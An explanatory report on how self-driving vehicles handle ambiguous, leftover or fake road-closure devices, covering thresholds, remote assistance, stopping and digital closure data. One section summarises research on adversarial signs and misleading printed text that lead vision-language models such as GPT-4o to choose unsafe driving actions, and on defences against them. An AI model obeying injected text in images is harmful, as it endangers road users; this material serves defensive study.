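A vehicle can slow down instead of continuing at full speed or stopping completely. If a false closure carries a penalty of 1 and a missed closure 100, and slowing down adds 0.1 but halves the expected harm if the road is closed, then the expected penalties are 100p for driving on, 0.1 + 50p for slowing down and 1 − p for treating the road as closed, where p is the probability that it is closed. Slowing down has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 0.2% and about 1.8%. The tipped cone, at 0.3%, falls in this range, while the row of cones is still above it.

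Slowing down also gives the vehicle time to gather information. A vehicle that slows from 65 to 35 mph can get close enough for a cone to look almost three times as tall before it has to decide. Waymo added a similar response to its cars in June 2026. Slowing down works badly when fast traffic behind doesn't expect it, or when a better view doesn't help, as with a chair whose meaning is no clearer at 10 metres than at 50.

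Changing lanes is a good choice if only one lane is in doubt and the next is clearly open. A vehicle that merges early loses almost nothing if its original lane turns out to be open. Changing lanes fails in dense traffic, and it is dangerous if the neighbouring lane is the closed one. Some of the Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in May possibly did so because their software gave too much weight to other hazards.

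The vehicle can avoid having to interpret the device by taking another route, which usually adds a few minutes. But it has to decide before the last junction, and it needs an alternative that it can legally and technically use. The Waymo cars that got stuck near a San Francisco ramp in April 2024 had no such alternative.

Other traffic can be useful evidence. If ten cars in a row pass a fallen ROAD CLOSED sign and come out on the far side, the road is probably open. Following other cars is particularly helpful in a lane shift, where they trace the new path. But drivers copy one another, so nine of the ten may have just followed the first, and a truck that drives between the cones may belong to the road crew.

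An automated vehicle that copies other drivers can repeat their mistakes. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026 was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Four other vehicles then passed the bus illegally.

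### Asking a person

The Waymo car in Austin instead sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by yet another driver. Nobody was hurt.

Companies stress that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but this one evidently didn't. As a safeguard, a vehicle could treat a remote answer as further evidence instead of a final decision. Suppose a vehicle is 90% sure that a road is closed, and its remote staff answer correctly 98% of the time. After an answer of "open", the probability of a closure is still about 16%, far above a 1% threshold, so the vehicle should wait and ask someone else.

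Ambiguous cones are a standard reason for a car to ask a human agent for help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets an atypical cone layout and asks which lane the cones close. The agent can rewind the camera feeds and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected, then mark a lane as closed or tell the car to use a particular one. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it often resolves the question before the agent answers.

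Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave an "unusual road closure" as an example of when a truck might ask for remote help, in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026. It credits better lane changes and avoidance. Because these figures are shares of all remote interactions, the number involving such obstacles may have fallen less than the percentages suggest. Getting round an obstacle is also easier than working out whether it marks a closure.

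Staff intervention rates would be more useful, but all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose them, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a company's success at unusual closures is due to its software and how much to its staff.

### How long can the vehicle wait for an answer?

The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 to those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agent's thinking time matters more, since Waymo's letter to Markey gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds".

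If that wait lasts ten seconds, a vehicle at 65 mph travels 290 metres before it gets an answer and then, on the earlier braking assumptions, needs another 134 metres to stop. It would therefore have to ask 424 metres before the closure, where a freeway cone is about 3 pixels tall in the example camera's image. In practice, it would have to ask in response to a sign or an arrow board, or slow down first. At 25 mph, the total distance is about 140 metres.

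*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed answers in a driving simulator, with software standing in for the remote operator. When the operator ignored a delay of 200 milliseconds, 81% of right turns ended in a collision. A map that projected the risk forward to the moment when the answer would take effect reduced this to 9%. With a delay of 400 milliseconds, the map reduced the collision rate only from 97% to 73%.

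These figures are weak evidence of the crash rates of real services, because the researchers set up conflicts with another vehicle and the simulated operator allowed any manoeuvre with a perceived collision risk of up to 30%. Real vehicles are also supposed to check for collisions themselves. But the experiment does suggest that vehicles should send remote agents questions whose answers change slowly, since agents are much better placed to help with those. The answer to "Which lane do these cones close?" will usually be the same a minute later, while the answer to "Can I merge now?" can change within half a second.

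Remote staff can give wrong guidance even when they are not rushed. In 2021, a Waymo taxi in Arizona got stuck at a row of cones after remote staff gave it incorrect guidance. According to a BBC report in the AI Incident Database, the taxi stayed still after workers had cleared the cones, then twice drove away as the roadside team approached. 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, a blog post on the same ride, argues that occasional errors by the car and its staff are to be expected, and that the real failure was that the car did not recover gracefully. That seems fair, and a vehicle that has just received bad advice should at least stay put until someone reaches it.

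### When many vehicles ask at once

In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues studied how many requests for help one person can handle. They asked 23 people with no experience of remote operation to guide simulated cars through motorway road works. Between one and four cars requested help at the same time, and participants had two minutes to get them all through.

As simultaneous requests increased, participants missed more of them and waits grew longer. Perceived workload rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Participants did best when they chose from paths that the car suggested. They rated this method 82 out of 100 for usability, compared with 65 for placing points on the road and 58 for drawing a path. But the experiment left out network delay, and choosing a path works only if the car suggests a suitable one, which it may be unable to do when it encounters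 a hand-lettered detour board.

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation first, a step the company added "out of an abundance of caution", according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But at about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

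Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than the delayed answers, such as ordinary congestion. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault.

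Remote assistance works well as long as cars need help at different times, but a backlog forms when too many send requests at once. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 500 cars each send a request every two minutes, 250 arrive every minute and the queue grows by 110 a minute. A storm that brought down trees all over a city could produce hundreds of improvised closures in an evening and have much the same effect as the power cut.

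The waiting cars also made the delay worse for everyone else. Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that emergency staff were on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

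Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there need less confirmation. This gives each car a better prior. The same approach could work for a storm or a marathon if somebody marks the right area.

### Where to stop

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle falls back on. To reach it, the vehicle typically slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights. This works well where there is a wide shoulder or an empty parking bay, but much less well in a live freeway lane.

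If a truck changes lanes and reveals a stationary robotaxi 60 metres ahead, a driver doing 65 mph has about two seconds before hitting it. Suppose a stop in that lane is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary false closure. The threshold for stopping there would be 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, so the row of cones at 4.8% would not justify it. The vehicle should slow down and merge or head for the shoulder. If cones block every lane, it has to stop, but slowing down early warns the traffic behind.

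Moving a stopped vehicle out of a live lane is difficult. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had never used it outside training. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Stopping on city streets can also cause harm. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A planner that gives every stop the same small penalty would treat delaying an ambulance the same as delaying a commuter.

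### How cautious should the vehicle be?

The main reason for caution is that a mistake can kill a road worker, while a stopped car can usually drive off again a few minutes later, as most did in San Francisco. The vehicle's probability estimates are also least reliable for unfamiliar devices, which is a good reason to leave a margin for error. A low threshold for stopping does let anyone with a few cones stop traffic, but deliberate deception is a separate problem.

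But people can also die when a stationary robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and short delays add up over a large fleet. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in early 2026. If they met one doubtful device every 1,000 miles and blocked a lane for five minutes at each one, they would obstruct traffic for more than 300 hours a week.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case against stopping by default. They argue that it lowers the vehicle's own collision risk but relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary car. Their examples include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, and several that pulled over during severe weather in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked a ramp. They want vehicles to understand officers' gestures and spoken instructions, and to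 accept more guidance from people.

The examples show that bad stops happen, but not how often stopping prevents something worse. Some of the 11 incidents listed even support stopping, such as those in which driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. The proposed remedy also depends on someone being there to give instructions, but a resident who puts a chair over a pothole normally goes back indoors.

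Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different actions. The evidence supports a very low threshold for slowing down or moving away from a doubtful lane, and a much higher one for stopping where other traffic has no way round. Developers would have to set these thresholds for each type of road, but none of the studies above measures the consequences they would need to weigh. Graded responses also help only if the vehicle detects its own uncertainty. The Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix did not recognise them, so nothing may have prompted the cars to slow down or request help.

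## How can a vehicle tell a genuine device from a leftover, a prank or a deception?

A vehicle that slows down or turns away on weak evidence is safer for road workers, but anyone with a cone can exploit this. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped about ten driverless cars in one night by putting cones on their bonnets. A vehicle that ignored suspicious devices would be harder to stop this way, but it might also drive over a ladder that a firefighter laid across the lane.

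### Three separate questions

The vehicle has to work out whether an object is a traffic control device, whether it is in force (meaning that it applies to traffic at this place and time), and whether someone with authority put it there. The answers often differ:

| Object | A device? | In force? | Placed with authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone standing in a car park | Yes | Not for the road | Probably, by the site owner |
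| Road works sign left after the work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stop sign on the back of a maintenance truck | Yes | No | Nobody has placed it yet |
| Stop sign printed on a shirt | No | No | No |
| Resident's cone guarding a parking space | Yes | No | No |
| Firefighter's ladder across a lane | Yes, improvised | Yes | Yes |
| Patrol cars holding back traffic | No | Yes | Yes |

Most research on recognition deals only with identifying the device. Courts presume that a plausible device is official, which helps human drivers judge its authority, but that presumption doesn't show whether the device was left behind after the work finished.

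A device can also come into force or stop being in force within seconds. In one ROADWork sequence that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a worker holds up a STOP sign and then switches to SLOW as a truck passes.

ROADWork's labels for active and inactive work zones are the nearest thing to training data on whether a device still applies. An active zone must have objects on a road or pavement where a vehicle or pedestrian could travel. The label therefore depends heavily on location, and a cone forgotten in a lane could easily count as active. A system trained on these labels would learn where devices matter, but probably not how to recognise those left behind after work has ended.

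### Cues to authority at a fresh crash

Suppose two cars collided a few minutes ago, just beyond a bend. The first firefighters have laid a ladder across the lane before the bend and run to the casualties. The table compares the usual cues at planned road works with those at this crash:

| Cue | Planned road works | The crash |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Often visible during working hours | Out of sight |
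| Vehicles with flashing lights | Often present | One fire engine, hidden by the bend |
| Advance signs | Usually present | None |
| Agreement with other devices | Rows of matching cones and signs | None, and the painted lines show an open lane |
| Published closure | Often available | Not yet |

The emergency closure is real but has none of the five cues. A job that ended yesterday could still have three of them if the crew hasn't collected its signs and cones and nobody has updated the published closure. A system that only counted cues would rate the leftover site as more likely to be genuine than the emergency closure.

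A better system would count a missing cue only against the kinds of closure that normally have it. A lack of advance signs is good evidence against planned freeway work but almost none against a crash. To check for a crash, the vehicle could look for signs such as debris, stationary cars or drivers turning round. A lack of workers is weak evidence that a site has closed for good, and an open trench is just as dangerous when nobody is working there.

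One strong cue can be enough to identify a genuine closure. In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break set up to clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* mentions no sign of the closure other than the patrol cars. A vehicle that required two independent cues could have rejected that closure.

### What a filter against fakes would reject

Jason Carr, a video maker in Arizona, wore a shirt with a stop sign on it to see how Waymo's cars would react. Carscoops reported that the cars stopped for him several times, even when he stayed on the pavement. They stopped less consistently at night, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

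The incident summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes the car as mistaking a shirt for a real traffic signal. Carr, who wore the shirt, thought the car might have taken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, in which case stopping would be sensible.

A filter could reject the sign on the shirt because it moves with a person, is missing from the stored map, sits lower than a sign on a post and reflects little light. But a road worker's paddle also has the first three properties, and a home-made paddle could have all four.

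Overall accuracy can hide the harm from such a filter. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 apparent closures, of which 900 are planned, 50 are genuine but improvised, and 50 are not in force. Obeying all of them would be correct 950 times. A filter might accept 99% of the planned closures, 20% of the improvised ones and 10% of those not in force. It would be correct 946 times, almost as often, but would reject 40 of the 50 improvised closures.

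However, the filter would miss 49 genuine closures, while obeying everything would miss none. If a missed closure is 100 times as harmful as a false one, as in the earlier example, the filter causes about 98 times as much harm as obeying everything. These numbers are invented, but improvised closures are rare, so a real filter can also reject most of them with little effect on its accuracy score.

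### Cones on bonnets and a toy road sign

Mission Local (2023) followed the San Francisco protesters, members of a group called Safe Street Rebel, on the night of July 8 as they stopped two Cruise cars and a Waymo. The group said company staff could reach a stopped car within about ten minutes.

The cones that night carried the name of PG&E, the local utility, so they were probably genuine. The protesters said they collected abandoned cones and left in place those that marked hazards. But a passer-by can't always tell what a cone is for.

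The reason the cars stopped is unclear. Mission Local wrote that the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson said this was a misunderstanding of how the vehicles work. Neither company would tell NPR why cones disabled its cars, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). A cone on the bonnet might block a sensor, or the software might treat any object touching the car as a possible collision. In either case, the protests would reveal little about how the cars judge cones on the road.

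Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers program automated vehicles to be overly conservative, so ordinary objects can make them stop or swerve. Wan had studied open-source driving software, not Waymo's or Cruise's.

A self-driving fleet can stop for cones where nothing is closed and still miss real closures. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations, KQED reported. Some of the cars had driven through yellow emergency tape.

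Some people who put out unofficial devices have an understandable complaint. In May 2026, residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance because up to 50 empty Waymo cars were arriving within an hour. Eight cars entered anyway and got stuck trying to turn round, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026). This was probably worse for everyone than if the cars had stayed out or carried on as normal.

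A San Francisco resident put out a cone with a home-printed sign to try to stop Waymo's cars from detouring onto a dead-end street. The cars later stopped offering pick-ups and drop-offs there, but Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* notes that a routing update could also explain the change.

### Altered signs

Deception can also mean altering a real sign so that software misses or misreads it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers that hide signs from research models also work on production cars. They drove four recent car models past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs at 5 mph, on a car park roof in sunny weather.

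In tests of stickers meant to fool cars' sign recognition, 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the papers that introduced the methods reported an average of 51.6%. This is reassuring about stickers designed without access to a car's software, but the results may not apply to robotaxis because the cars tested had driver-assistance systems.

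Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory partly explains the low rate. The researchers showed the cars a sign for one second and then hid it. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory for at least a minute afterwards and deleted it only when they passed the spot.

When a car remembers the signs it has detected, real signs are harder to hide but fakes are more likely to be accepted. Suppose a car checks for a sign 20 times on its approach, and each check is independent. A sticker that hides a real sign in 95% of checks hides it throughout the approach only 36% of the time (0.95^20). A fake that passes 5% of checks enters the car's memory 64% of the time, because it only has to pass once. Long memory could also cause errors with devices that change. For example, a car might keep obeying STOP after a worker has turned the paddle to SLOW.

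Light and shadow can disrupt recognition without anyone touching the sign. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four ordinary classifiers on a set of American signs. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on normal images, but 41% to 48% accurate on images with simulated light patterns chosen to cause errors.

Researchers compared their own training method, which uses written descriptions of signs, with nine existing defences. Each of the nine lowered accuracy in at least one case. Compressing the images, for example, raised one network's accuracy on German signs with printed patches by 8.7 percentage points but lowered it on shadowed signs by 11.8. The new method improved accuracy in every test with altered signs. However, the alterations were designed to fool other networks, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against alterations designed to defeat it.

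None of these defences would help with the cones in San Francisco or the leftover sign, because those devices are unaltered and a perfect classifier would identify them correctly.

### Misleading words

Vision-language models (VLMs) are attractive for interpreting improvised devices because they can read hand-lettered boards. But a vehicle that follows written instructions can also follow ones it should ignore.

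Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used software to design signs that would make a VLM choose a particular unsafe action. They tested the signs on driving photographs that the software hadn't used during the design, then printed some for a small robot car with an obstacle ahead. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the researchers were trying to produce:

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
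|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The signs had a large effect on GPT-4o. Their effect on InternVL looks smaller after accounting for the errors it made without a sign. In one robot test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

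Both models are old by late 2026, and a commercial vehicle would normally have separate collision checks, but the weakness is widespread. *SCAM* (2025) introduced a set of real-world photographs containing misleading words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that these photographs reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

Checking a sign's words against the rest of the scene is an imperfect remedy because context can mislead a model too. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 15 models 781 generated images in which the printed text conflicted with what the scene suggested. Even when the text was clear, the models replaced it with something more plausible in 8% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Blurring the text made this more common.

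A model that uses the surrounding scene to guess a sign's words might misread an unusual warning as an ordinary one. The risk is greater with worn and hand-lettered signs, which are harder to read and often say something unexpected. Because the model used the scene to guess the words, their agreement with the scene is not independent evidence that the sign is genuine.

### Can software judge which signs to obey?

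Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, gave seven VLM-based agents images containing either helpful text, such as a warning, or misleading text. The agents' tasks were editing pictures and handling household objects.

One defence treated every instruction or warning in the image as an attack and removed it. Another used three steps. The first model call listed the text and symbols, the second judged whether they were helpful or misleading, and the third planned the action. The results for a GPT-4o agent that edited pictures, with simple added text, were:

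| Defence | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| Remove all instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 1.1% | 99.0% |

The filter achieved perfect security by making the agent ignore every warning. GPT-5 had a similar weakness even without a defence. In a comparison of the seven models, it followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the helpful text, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only successful deceptions. With the three steps, it followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text.

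The three-step method is promising, but Chang and colleagues present only two driving examples, both edited street scenes. The model responded correctly to both with the method, but without it turned because of a billboard in one and drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign in the other. The method also needs three model calls in sequence, which could take too long at speed. It was much weaker against invisible image changes designed with full access to the model, which still made the agent follow misleading instructions 34% to 56% of the time. Such changes are harder to make on a street than in a digital file.

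More fundamentally, the second step checks whether obeying the text seems appropriate, not who put it there. It could accept a prankster's ROAD CLOSED sign in a believable place or reject a genuine but odd detour.

Authentication would let a vehicle check a sign's authority directly, for instance by accepting only signs that can prove their origin. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works only with a fixed set of trusted parties, which public streets and disaster zones don't have. The first person at a crash may have no way to authenticate anything. Proof of origin also wouldn't have exposed the San Francisco protest, because the protesters were using a utility's cones.

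### Obey any plausible closure, or demand corroboration?

A vehicle that obeys every plausible closure protects road workers and doesn't have to judge whether the closure is authorised, but it is open to pranks. Requiring other evidence that a closure is genuine would keep more cars moving, but this approach fails at crashes that have just happened, where a mistake could kill someone.

The case for obeying is stronger for closures. With the earlier threshold of about 1%, the vehicle should ignore an apparent closure only when it is about 99% sure the road is open. The cues in the crash example rarely justify that much confidence. A vehicle might be that sure on a street where hundreds of cars have safely passed the same lone cone, and it could then drive past with care. None of the studies above measures how often leftover or fake devices appear on real streets.

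A vehicle should require corroboration before obeying a sign that tells it to do something it would otherwise avoid, such as proceeding towards an obstacle or turning into an oncoming lane. Following a fake instruction of this kind can cause a crash, whereas a fake closure usually just causes a delay. The corroboration could come from an officer's gestures, the movement of other traffic or a remote agent who can see the scene. The vehicle should keep its collision checks running regardless of any sign.

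If a hand-lettered DETOUR board points the wrong way up a one-way street, the vehicle should accept the implied warning that the road ahead is closed, but it shouldn't follow the arrow until something else confirms that the street is clear.

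## Would better devices or digital notice of closures solve the problem?

A vehicle wouldn't have to interpret a hand-lettered DETOUR board if first responders carried a proper sign, or if the vehicle received notice of the closure before it arrived. Road agencies can work on both by making devices more uniform and visible and by publishing closures as data.

### What the manual recommends for automated vehicles

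The 11th edition of the MUTCD has a short Part 5 on automated vehicles, which several states have copied into their own manuals. California's version, in Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), lists six measures for temporary traffic control zones:

- signs of consistent type, spacing and mounting height
- an END ROAD WORK sign to show where the zone ends
- wider retroreflective material on channelising devices, or shorter gaps between them, to help sensors at night and in bad weather
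- continuous painted markings at the start of the zone and wherever lanes shift
- raised pavement markers only as an addition to painted markings, not a replacement
- removal of outdated markings as soon as practicable on long-term jobs

Agencies don't have to take any of these measures, but those that want to accommodate automation better "should consider" them. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), the opening chapter of the same part, adds that the manual sets no maintenance levels for devices and no standard for digital infrastructure. TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025) is almost identical. Neither state gives figures for how much any measure would improve detection.

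Placing cones closer together could help keep cars out of closed freeway lanes. On a 65 mph road, cones along a closed lane may stand 130 feet apart, which gives a car 1.2 seconds to swerve between them. At 65 feet, it would have about half a second to move 8 feet sideways, which no ordinary car can do without hitting a cone. But a slower car could still get through, and one missing cone would restore the 130-foot gap. The crew would need about 81 cones per mile instead of 41 and would spend longer beside traffic placing them.

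Wider reflective bands return more light at night, but they don't make a distant cone larger in the camera image. Removing old painted lines would stop them from conflicting with the cones, but the recommendation to remove them covers only long-term work, so a one-night closure would still have misleading lines.

Uniformity also comes slowly. Minnesota is replacing its own RIGHT LANE CLOSED and LEFT LANE CLOSED signs with the national designs, according to MnLTAP's *Signs of the times*, a summary for local road agencies. With no deadline, the old signs will stay in use until they wear out, so the last ones a vehicle encounters will probably be badly worn as well as nonstandard.

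The most relevant advice on improvised devices, in the opening chapter, is that agencies should, as far as practicable, plan emergency traffic control in advance and use devices that comply with the manual. Firefighters whose engine carries enough cones will need to use its ladder as a barrier less often.

### From the road crew to the vehicle

The usual American format for publishing closures is the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). Its successor, the Connected Work Zones standard, came out in 2025. Suppose a contractor plans to close the right-hand lane of a freeway overnight. The information could reach a vehicle as follows:

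1. The contractor enters the location, lanes and times in the agency's closure system, and staff approve them. California's system takes about 50,000 such requests a month, according to ITE's *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025), a survey by the engineering institute that maintains the new standard.
2. Software converts the approved closure into the standard format and adds it to the agency's public feed.
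3. The crew arrives and switches on a connected arrow board, which has satellite positioning and a data link. The board reports its location, the direction it faces and the arrow it is showing. Its manufacturer passes this to the agency through a separate device feed.
4. The agency matches the board to the planned closure and corrects the public entry.
5. Mapping companies, carmakers or fleet operators download the feed and send the closure to their vehicles over the mobile network.
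6. The vehicle adds the closure to its stored map, then takes another route or approaches expecting a closed lane.

Connected cones and barrels work in much the same way. Some transmit only their position, so a crew can use them to mark the two ends of a work zone.

A roadside radio unit can skip most of these steps by broadcasting directly to vehicles within range. Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* (2026) describes a road safety message, published by the standards body SAE in 2023, that can notify vehicles of lane closures.

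Workers can also broadcast to vehicles. In a demonstration on a closed section of Interstate 395, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute gave a flagger a vest that transmitted the wearer's position. The vehicle didn't read the flagger's sign reliably, so the team put a motion sensor on the pole and had the vest broadcast whether the sign showed STOP or SLOW. The team said in U.S. DOT's *Automated Driving System-Work Zones Technical Peer Exchange* (2024) that a different automated vehicle might not respond to the message even if it received it.

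### Where delays and position errors come in

The planned schedule can be wrong. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) gives the example of a 10-mile work zone scheduled from 11 pm to 6 am for three weeks. On a given night, the crew may work along only 3 of those miles and stay until 6:30 am. A vehicle that followed the schedule would avoid 7 open miles all night, then expect the other 3 to be open from 6:00 to 6:30, when they would still be closed.

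Asking workers to report changes by hand has often failed, because their attention is on the road work. Once someone enters a change, California's feed updates within one or two minutes. A car at 65 mph covers about 2.2 miles in two minutes, so even a prompt update can come too late for the first vehicles.

Connected devices reduce these errors but introduce others. In Caltrans' test-track trials, connected barrels reported their positions to within 50 centimetres. That is accurate enough to identify a 12-foot lane, but not to determine from two neighbouring cones which way a freeway taper slopes.

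The agency also has to work out which closure a device belongs to. Colorado told ITE that it infers this from the device's location, time and other properties, which adds uncertainty. If an arrow board is still on after the scheduled finish, Colorado's software keeps the closure active. This works well when a crew runs late, but it also keeps a closure active when someone has forgotten to switch off the board. *Maximizing Data Quality and Fitness for Purpose of Work Zone Data* (2025), a research proposal from the TRB Committee on RTSMO, a group of transport specialists, reports that vendors frequently fail to deactivate devices after the work ends and that some devices are left running in car parks.

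Outdated information can be dangerous. Austin officials described a collision in which an automated vehicle tried to avoid a lane that had reopened after road works. They didn't say whether the vehicle was relying on an old map entry, a feed or something else.

An inaccurate entry can still be useful for choosing a route. If it shows only that a crew is working on 3 of the next 10 miles, each mile has a 30% chance of being closed. That is far above the 1% threshold used earlier for turning away, so the vehicle should take another road if a reasonable one exists. Waymo's cars might have done this at the pre-planned closures in Phoenix. Choosing a lane requires much better data, and the vehicle still has to check the position of the cones itself.

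### How many agencies publish closures?

Thirty-five states were publishing work zone data in one of the two standard formats in 2026, according to U.S. DOT's *Connected Corridors*. The U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) reports that the federal registry had 40 active feeds in June.

A state that has a feed may not publish all its closures. Wisconsin's feed covers about 12,000 scheduled events a year on state highways but omits local roads, according to the National Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse. That is a serious gap for robotaxis in cities. Florida had about 530 active construction projects in December 2025, but its transportation department wasn't publishing device feeds from the arrow boards on them.

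None of these agencies gives an error rate. The Volpe Center checks feeds for systemic errors and compliance with the format, but a correctly formatted entry can still have the wrong lane. The TRB committee says many feeds aren't reliable enough for navigation services and carmakers, which hesitate to use them partly because they would be liable for wrong information. The committee's proposal to study the problem, which would cost $500,000 to $749,000, was listed as unfunded.

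A proper measurement would compare the feed with what is on the road. According to the National Academies, New Mexico requires three inspections a day of a 20-mile project on Interstate 40, which staff do remotely by comparing dashcam images with the work zone plan. Comparing the same images with the feed could show how often it lists closures that aren't there or omits real ones.

### European road-works warnings

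Europe has put more emphasis on direct radio. Germany's motorway operator has fitted warning trailers with transmitters that send a standard road-works warning to approaching vehicles, and some Volkswagen models can receive it. The trailer travels with the crew, so the warning can cover short jobs that are missing from long-term plans. But the warning reaches only vehicles with a compatible receiver.

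European law also covers more than planned work. A 2013 EU regulation on free safety information for drivers on the main trans-European roads includes short-term road works, unprotected accident areas and unmanaged road blockages. The last two are crashes and obstructions that nobody has properly marked yet. Someone still has to detect and report them before a warning can go out.

### Pennsylvania's demonstration project

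Pennsylvania tried to find out how useful this kind of help is. The state's transportation department, PennDOT, wrote in its *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Grant Application* that automated test vehicles performed poorly in work zones and routinely needed human intervention. Many testers avoided work zones. The federal government awarded the project $8.4 million.

PennDOT's *Deployment Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (2022) describes three aids: radio links on devices, workers and vehicles; coatings that make markings and devices more visible to sensors; and a detailed digital map of each work zone. A Penn State van would map the site, and a Carnegie Mellon automated car would then drive through it. The plan had 17 scenarios, two of them in two versions, for a total of 19 layouts. The team would test them in simulation and on a track before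 trying at least three on public roads, including one in a city, one on a limited-access highway and one with a moving work crew.

One round of track tests used a two-lane shift and a single lane shared by traffic in both directions under a temporary signal. The car drove with and without radio messages, according to U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS*. The goal was to match an undistracted human driver.

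The project's public pages show no final results. In November 2026, PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project* still described the testing in the future tense. An older version of that page listed a final report, so one may exist. Penn State's *Introduction to the Project*, last updated in January 2025, had "to be added" under both publications and data.

The most informative finding so far comes from the Penn State team, which said at the federal meeting in February 2024 that its project hadn't been able to rely on signs at night and in bad weather and had depended more on the map and radio messages. The plan called for devices laid out to the state's guidelines, so the signs were presumably decent. The remark is a good argument for digital notice, but it also suggests that the car would have struggled at the same site without that notice.

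Without the missing results, agencies can't yet tell which aid to buy. Testing each of the three aids on and off would give eight combinations per site, and comparing them could show whether coatings add any benefit once a vehicle has a map. Caltrans, working partly with Toyota, is preparing a similar comparison of human drivers and automated vehicles before and after they receive standard work zone data. That project is due to finish in April 2027.

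### Which departures would benefit?

| Departure | Better devices | Digital notice |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or dirty | Help directly, through replacement and wider reflective bands | Helps, because the vehicle already expects a closure |
| Misplaced, missing or left behind | Closer spacing leaves smaller gaps; prompt removal prevents leftovers | Helps if the entry is current; otherwise it can confirm a leftover |
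| Local or foreign design | National designs help, but replacement takes years | Helps a lot, because the data format doesn't depend on the sign's appearance |
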